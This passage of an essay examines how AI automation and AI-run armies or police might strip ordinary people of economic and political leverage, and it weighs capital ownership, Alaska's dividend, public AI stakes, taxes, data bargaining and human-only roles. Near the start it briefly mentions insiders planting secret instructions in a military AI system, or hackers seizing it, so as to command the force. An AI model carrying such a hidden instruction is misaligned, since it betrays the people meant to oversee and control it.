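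*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that follow every order and put down any uprising. Even if each unit were as likely to refuse an order as a human soldier, the whole force could be more likely to obey. Suppose a crackdown needs 100 units, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If they all run on copies of the same model, they will probably make the same decision, so the chance that all obey is close to 90%. Human soldiers don't decide independently either, since they watch each other, but this also allows one soldier's refusal to spread into a mutiny.

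Watching a population takes a lot of labour as well. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and some 180,000 informants, together one for every 60 residents. An agent able to read messages and summarise phone calls could do much of that work for very little money. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with such systems to predict and stop protests before the protests put any pressure on officials.

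A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would take on a different risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that insiders could plant secret instructions in a military AI system, or an enemy could hack it, and that whoever did so could use the army rather than just disable it. A cautious dictator might therefore keep some human troops for a long time. But the engineers who build and maintain such a system are far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and they are less likely to have relatives in the crowd.

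This part of the argument also depends on robots and drones, which are further from replacing people than office agents are. If agents took over office work first, people could lose much of their economic leverage while the government still needed human soldiers, who might refuse to shoot them.

### Pensioners, courts and customers

Even if governments no longer needed people or had reason to fear them, elections, courts or compassion could still protect people's political power. The argument that people would lose that power therefore depends most on the premise that nothing would protect it, which is also the premise with the weakest evidence. Oil has helped dictators stay in power, but it has done little visible harm to rich democracies, and no modern state has ever been able to do without its people.

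Pensioners keep political power even though they do little paid work and are not drafted into the military. Governments are afraid to cut their pensions. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and in the 2024 American election about three quarters of people aged 65 and over voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24.

But pensioners have allies among workers. Most workers expect to grow old and have parents they care about, so they also want the state to treat old people well. The Nazi regime's murder of disabled people shows that such allies can have influence, but also how limited it can be. Between January 1940 and August 1941 the regime killed about 70,000 people in gas chambers, and its propaganda described people like them as a burden on those who worked. Hitler halted the programme after protests by relatives and clergy, whose support he wanted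 in wartime, but the killing continued by other means. If nobody's work were needed, people without jobs would have no working majority to speak for them. But they would be the majority themselves, which in a functioning democracy would give them more power than having such allies.

Courts and constitutions also tend to last. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Thailand's 2006 coup broke the pattern, but such collapses are still rare. However, nearly all rich democracies became rich through their people's work, so nobody can tell from this record whether their wealth protected them or their economies' need for so many people did.

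Court rulings also have little effect unless officials carry them out. If those officials were AI agents, the courts' power would depend largely on whether the agents obeyed the law or whoever was in office. People without wages would have more to lose if the courts failed. A worker whose savings the state confiscates can still earn wages, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment could lose their whole income.

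A much richer society could easily afford to look after everyone. If the economy were ten times its present size and owners gave up 5% of its income, that would pay everybody half of today's average income. In an essay, Laine reaches a similar conclusion with far less generous owners. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would take 16 years if it doubled every year.

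People don't always give what they can easily afford. Rich countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in official aid in 2024, less than half of the United Nations' target of 0.7%. The recipients were foreigners who had no vote in the donors' elections and whose work the donors mostly didn't need. A government might be kinder to its own citizens, and giving would be a much smaller sacrifice in a richer world. But people who live on a gift can be comfortable and still have no way to object if the giver reduces it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of this, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off but have less and less influence.

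Owners could do without ordinary people as customers, because total demand depends on total income, no matter who receives it. This answers the common objection that companies will always need consumers, whose spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If an economy produces 100 and workers get 60, workers can buy most of what it sells. If owners get all 100, they can spend it on data centres, land and rockets, and sell these things to each other. Companies that served ordinary households would shrink or close, unless they found other buyers. A plumbing supplier, for example, would lose its orders for family bathrooms but might do very well selling cooling systems for data centres.

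Owners might not spend everything they earned, and sales could slump for years while the economy adjusted. During that time, many companies would have good reason to support payments to the public. But people who spend a government payment have power as customers only while the payment continues. Their spending would protect them for long only if they already had enough political power to keep the payment, and then they wouldn't need that protection.

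Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest movements, new political coalitions and open conflict. He also argues that the most serious disruption may come from people's expectation of powerful AI as well as from the AI itself. Similarly, customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

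Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would be enough. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and a country that held back would fear falling behind its rivals. Whether resistance works probably depends on when it starts. A general strike in 2026 could still have stopped most of the economy in any country, and the soldiers sent to break it would have been people who could have refused orders.

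## What could give people leverage if their labour no longer does?

Most proposals for an automated economy are about how to pay people who no longer earn wages. But an income is not the same as power, because whoever pays it may be able to cut it. A right or an asset can replace the leverage of work only if it is hard to take away and its holders have some means of stopping anyone who tries.

### Owning the machines

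People could own a share of whatever replaces them. Shareholders receive dividends, and together they can vote out a company's directors. Most people now own far too little for this to help them. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the American Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about 50% of the wealth of the poorer half, and a cheap house does nothing to help make chips, robots or energy.

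Trammell and Patel expect full automation to widen these gaps without limit. In the past, when the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less because there were too few workers to run it, and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this check. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it. Another has $100,000, earns 7% and spends more than half of that, so its savings grow by 3% a year. After 50 years the first family is about 2,700 times as rich as the second, up from 100 times. They therefore want a steep, worldwide tax on capital and large inheritances. They would redistribute capital itself, because redistributing only its income would leave a few people in control.

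Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income falls to zero only in extreme cases, where machines replace people perfectly in everything or investments stay profitable however many machines there are. Fast progress makes the second case less likely because last year's chips become obsolete. As long as people still earn wages, a tax on capital can lower them. If savers invest only when they can keep 4% a year, a 20% tax on returns means a project must earn 5%. Nobody builds a factory that would have earned 4.5%, and the people who would have worked there are less productive. This is a good reason not to tax capital heavily too early, but it doesn't help people whose labour has already lost its value.

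Ownership also depends on somebody enforcing it. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi doubts that states would respect property claims indefinitely, and expects that AI systems would end up with most property if they were allowed to own it. Wealth did not protect Uganda's Asian minority, who owned much of the country's business but had little political power. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled them and handed their firms to his supporters. Shares that everybody owned would be safer, because a government that seized them would anger the whole population, including its own officials and soldiers.

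Universal capital grants aim to provide that kind of ownership. Britain gave most children born between 2002 and 2011 £250 or more in a trust fund. A new government then stopped the grants but left existing accounts alone, so ownership protected only the children who already had one. An American law of 2025 offers $1,000 in an investment account to each child born from 2025 to 2028. If it grew by 5% a year, the $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 on the child's 18th birthday.

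People can also sell the assets they are given. Russia handed out privatisation vouchers in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled many of the largest companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might be necessary to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska has run a public fund for half a century. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund's value at $91.9 billion, or about $153,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 people who receive the dividend. In October 2026 they got $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

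From 1983 to 2015 the dividend followed a formula in state law. In 2016, with the state short of oil money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of it, leaving $1,022 for each recipient. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like other spending. The amount has depended on yearly politics ever since (Commonwealth North, 2026). For the 2025 dividend, the governor proposed the formula's full amount, about $3,900, according to Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*, but Alaskans received $1,000 each. According to the same article, dividends tend to be higher in election years. Five years of data can't prove much, but the pattern is what we would expect if residents' votes protect the dividend better than the formula does.

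The fund has been much safer than the dividend. Voters wrote it into the state constitution in 1976, and legislators can't spend the principal. They can spend the earnings, but a state law caps the yearly withdrawal at 5% of the fund's average value, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The latest withdrawal was $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. The $1,000 dividends cost an amount equal to only 16% of the withdrawal, and they compete with schools and police for the money.

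Inflation can erode even the principal. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that, for a second year, none of the earnings were added to the principal to offset inflation. At 3% inflation, two years without that addition would reduce the existing principal's purchasing power by about 6%.

Alaskans can't sell their share of the Alaska Permanent Fund or sue to restore the old dividend formula. They can vote, but most of them also work and pay for local services, so Alaska doesn't show how people would fare with such a fund if votes were their only leverage.

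### Public stakes in AI companies

Governments took more interest in owning companies in 2026, as the table shows.

| Measure | Status in 2026 | Who would hold the stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Strong Fund | Launched in April with C$25 billion | Federal government | Universal Asset Owners |
| British AI venture fund | Launched with £500 million | Government | Congressional Research Service |
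| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | In a Senate committee since June | Public fund run by seven commissioners | Congressional Research Service |
| Voluntary stakes in US AI companies | White House talks, no published details by July | Federal government | Congressional Research Service |

Bernie Sanders's Senate bill is by far the most ambitious proposal. It would make certain AI companies give a fund a one-time transfer of half their equity, along with votes and board seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay each American about $1,000 a year at first. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no evidence that the bill will pass soon.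 If it did, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court.

The voluntary plan would give people much less. President Trump has talked of making the public "a partner with the companies", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, and OpenAI might donate shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. That is about $180 per American, and a 5% payout would give each person $9 a year. Canada's fund is worth roughly C$600 per Canadian, and Britain's about £7 per Briton. The British fund is meant to support domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay the public.

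A public stake with voting rights provides power as well as income, but officials would exercise that power. Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners could block decisions they thought would harm Americans, and the public could influence the commissioners only through politics. Oversight of the government's existing stakes is also weak. Fortune (2026) reports that Washington holds $27 billion of corporate stakes without anything like the special inspector general who oversaw the 2008 bank rescues. According to Axios, owning shares also gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. The more of its budget came from these companies, the more it would depend on them, as an oil state depends on oil.

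### What could the state tax?

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what governments should tax as wages shrink. As labour's share of income falls towards zero, so does the most that any tax on pay can raise. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing what people buy, which would tax existing fortunes when their owners spend them and, unlike a tax on investment returns, wouldn't penalise saving.

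Consumption tax rates could be high. In the earlier example of a country whose income doubles to 200 while its government needs 58, households might buy goods worth 120 before tax. A consumption tax would have to be 48% to cover the whole budget. Hungary has the highest standard rate of value-added tax in the European Union, at 27%.

Consumption is easier to tax than capital because people care where they live much more than where their money is. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return, which rapid automation might make possible. Factories without workers could also be built almost anywhere, including in international waters.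 Land can't be moved, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them can't raise more than that.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals, which include most of the largest AI companies, from its main provisions.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems reinvest most of what they produce and people consume little of it. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. In their simplest model, the best policy is to take about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year. That rate depends on how much people prefer having things now to having them later. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would still grow by 15%. With different assumptions about people's preferences, the rate rises to about 11%.

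These taxes could pay for a generous income, but most power would stay with the people who already hold it. An owner with $10 billion who buys goods worth $20 million a year would pay $9.6 million at the 48% rate, less than 0.1% of the fortune. The money would go to the government, which would decide how much to pass on. Part of Korinek and Lockwood's answer is to spread ownership before wages fall.

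### Bargaining over data

AI developers train agents on records of human work, so the people who produce those records might bargain over them. One person's records are worth little to a developer, but those of an entire occupation could be worth much more. The newsletter Data Leverage promotes "collective bargaining for information", in which groups would negotiate over access to their members' information as unions do over labour. Nicholas Vincent, Matt Prewitt and Hanlin Li set out the idea in a 2025 paper. The newsletter adds that developers need data to test agents as well as to train them. For instance, a firm testing whether an agent can keep a plumbing supplier's books needs examples from people who can do that job.

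However, withholding data is harder than withholding labour. A strike by 60% of a firm's bookkeepers stops most of its bookkeeping, but if 60% of the country's bookkeepers withhold their records, a developer can still buy the same kind of records from the rest. Strikers can also stop work again next year, while nobody can take back records already used to train a model.

Authors suing as a group have won a large sum from an AI company, but on narrow grounds. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle their class action. The judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors' strongest claim was that the company had downloaded pirated copies. They received a single payment and no say over later models.

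Developers could legally end the leverage people get from bargaining over their data by finding other data. In mathematics, proof-checking software can already check whether an agent's proof is correct, so the agent can practise without human examples. Data bargaining will probably last longest in work where only people can judge the result, and it will end there too if agents learn to judge those results.

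### Roles that only people may fill

The law can reserve a job for people even when a machine could do it. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Oregon had a similar law from 1951, and station attendants there kept their jobs for decades after self-service pumps made them unnecessary. In 2023 the legislature allowed self-service across the state, and the attendants could do little about it. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, and its legislature could repeal the ban just as easily.

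Customers or taxpayers also have to pay for jobs that the law reserves for humans, and a country that reserves many of them may fall behind one that doesn't. The person in the job may become a formality. If an agent writes 200 medical reports a day and a doctor has two minutes to sign each one, she is still paid but has little time to use her own judgement.

A few roles reserved for humans could give people disproportionate leverage if those who hold them can refuse orders. In the earlier example, an army that ran on copies of one AI model obeyed about 90% of the time. If an order also needs the consent of ten human commanders who each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten consent is only 35%. A ruler could pick loyal commanders, so how they are appointed matters as much as the rule that they be human. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people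 should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no means of enforcing the agreement.

Trammell and Patel suggest a more disturbing source of power. People who are no longer needed for production might still be able to cause destruction, perhaps with help from AI, and so demand a say. They hope that societies could design a safer version that gives people enough power to influence laws but not enough to cripple the world. It is hard to see how this would work, because nobody can promise that every angry individual will hold back, the way a union can promise to end a strike. The rich and the state would therefore have more reason to disarm people than to bargain with them.

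### Steering the technology

Governments could try to preserve labour's leverage rather than replace it. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that engineers, managers and governments all put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that help people do new things. When machines can imitate workers, those workers lose bargaining power, and the trap is that they then also lack the power to change course. He pointed out that the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital, which encourages firms to automate even when people are cheaper.

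Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and her employer also pays 7.65% in payroll tax, for a total of $43,060. An agent that does the same job for $42,000 would save the firm money, but removing the payroll tax would make the worker cheaper and save her job. If the agent's price then fell to $4,000, the government would have to tax it at 900% to match her $40,000 wage. Korinek and Lockwood accordingly think that steering technology towards tools that complement workers can help at first but becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value. Trammell and Patel call a permanent programme of this kind hopeless.

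Actual attempts to tax automation have been mild. In the late 2010s, South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation, a change newspapers called the first robot tax. The country still has more industrial robots per factory worker than almost any other.

Drago and Laine would begin with defences against AI catastrophes, such as attacks with engineered viruses, because fear of such catastrophes gives governments a reason to put powerful AI under central control. They would then spread AI widely, first as tools that extend what people can do, and later as systems that answer directly to individual users. They also want institutions to be more responsive to ordinary people's needs.

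A personal agent could be an asset, since it could find a person work, manage her savings or check what officials tell her. But if it runs in a company's data centre, the company can switch it off or raise the price. A model on her own computer is much harder to take away, but she would be competing with firms that run thousands of stronger agents. Records of how she uses the agent could also help train an AI to replace her.

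### Bargaining before the work runs out

Someone in power has to grant or protect almost everything on this list. People can press for these things while their labour is still needed, but later they may only be able to ask. This timing argument follows the logic of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise. A promise made under threat is unreliable once the threat has passed, so people with temporary power should demand something that lasts. The American dockworkers' 62% raise comes from a six-year contract. If ports need far fewer people when it expires, the union will have to negotiate the next contract from a weaker position. Shares in the port companies or a permanent seat on their boards would outlast the contract.

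Workers could lose the chance to bargain before their work loses its value. In Edhan and Hellman's model of finance, investors start to rely less on workers' savings while the savings are still useful, because they expect those savings to dwindle. Employers and governments that expected to need less labour could prepare in the same way, for example by keeping enough AI agents ready to run a port through a strike.

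The workers with the most leverage may have the least reason to use it before they lose it. Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement", in which firms stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss the ones they have, and only later replace managers. The first people affected would be job applicants, who can't strike because they have no job, while senior staff would still be benefiting from the agents.

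One objection is that a right won today still needs someone to enforce it later. Alaska's dividend formula failed while Alaskans had both jobs and votes. The timing argument therefore favours rights that are hard to repeal and that many people hold separately, such as shares in their own names or a constitutional clause that only a referendum can change. Automated courts and police might not uphold even these.

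Acting early also carries a risk. If full replacement never comes, heavy capital taxes could lower wages without any benefit, as Albrecht warns. Korinek and Lockwood prefer public shareholdings because their returns adjust automatically, staying modest if AI stalls and growing large if it transforms the economy. But the government would first have to acquire the shares. Korinek and Lockwood note that a surprise levy on existing capital does less economic damage than a continuing tax, but is impractical because investors would fear another levy. The Sanders bill has this problem. A government that bought shares at market prices would avoid it but might overpay. The Congressional Research Service describes American share prices in August 2026 as historically high, and notes that earlier investment booms, from canals to the dot-com companies, often ended in a crash.

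It also found no evidence by July of widespread job losses from AI. So in 2026 most working-age people in rich countries still had the leverage to win lasting rights, but little in their working lives had yet given them a reason to use it.
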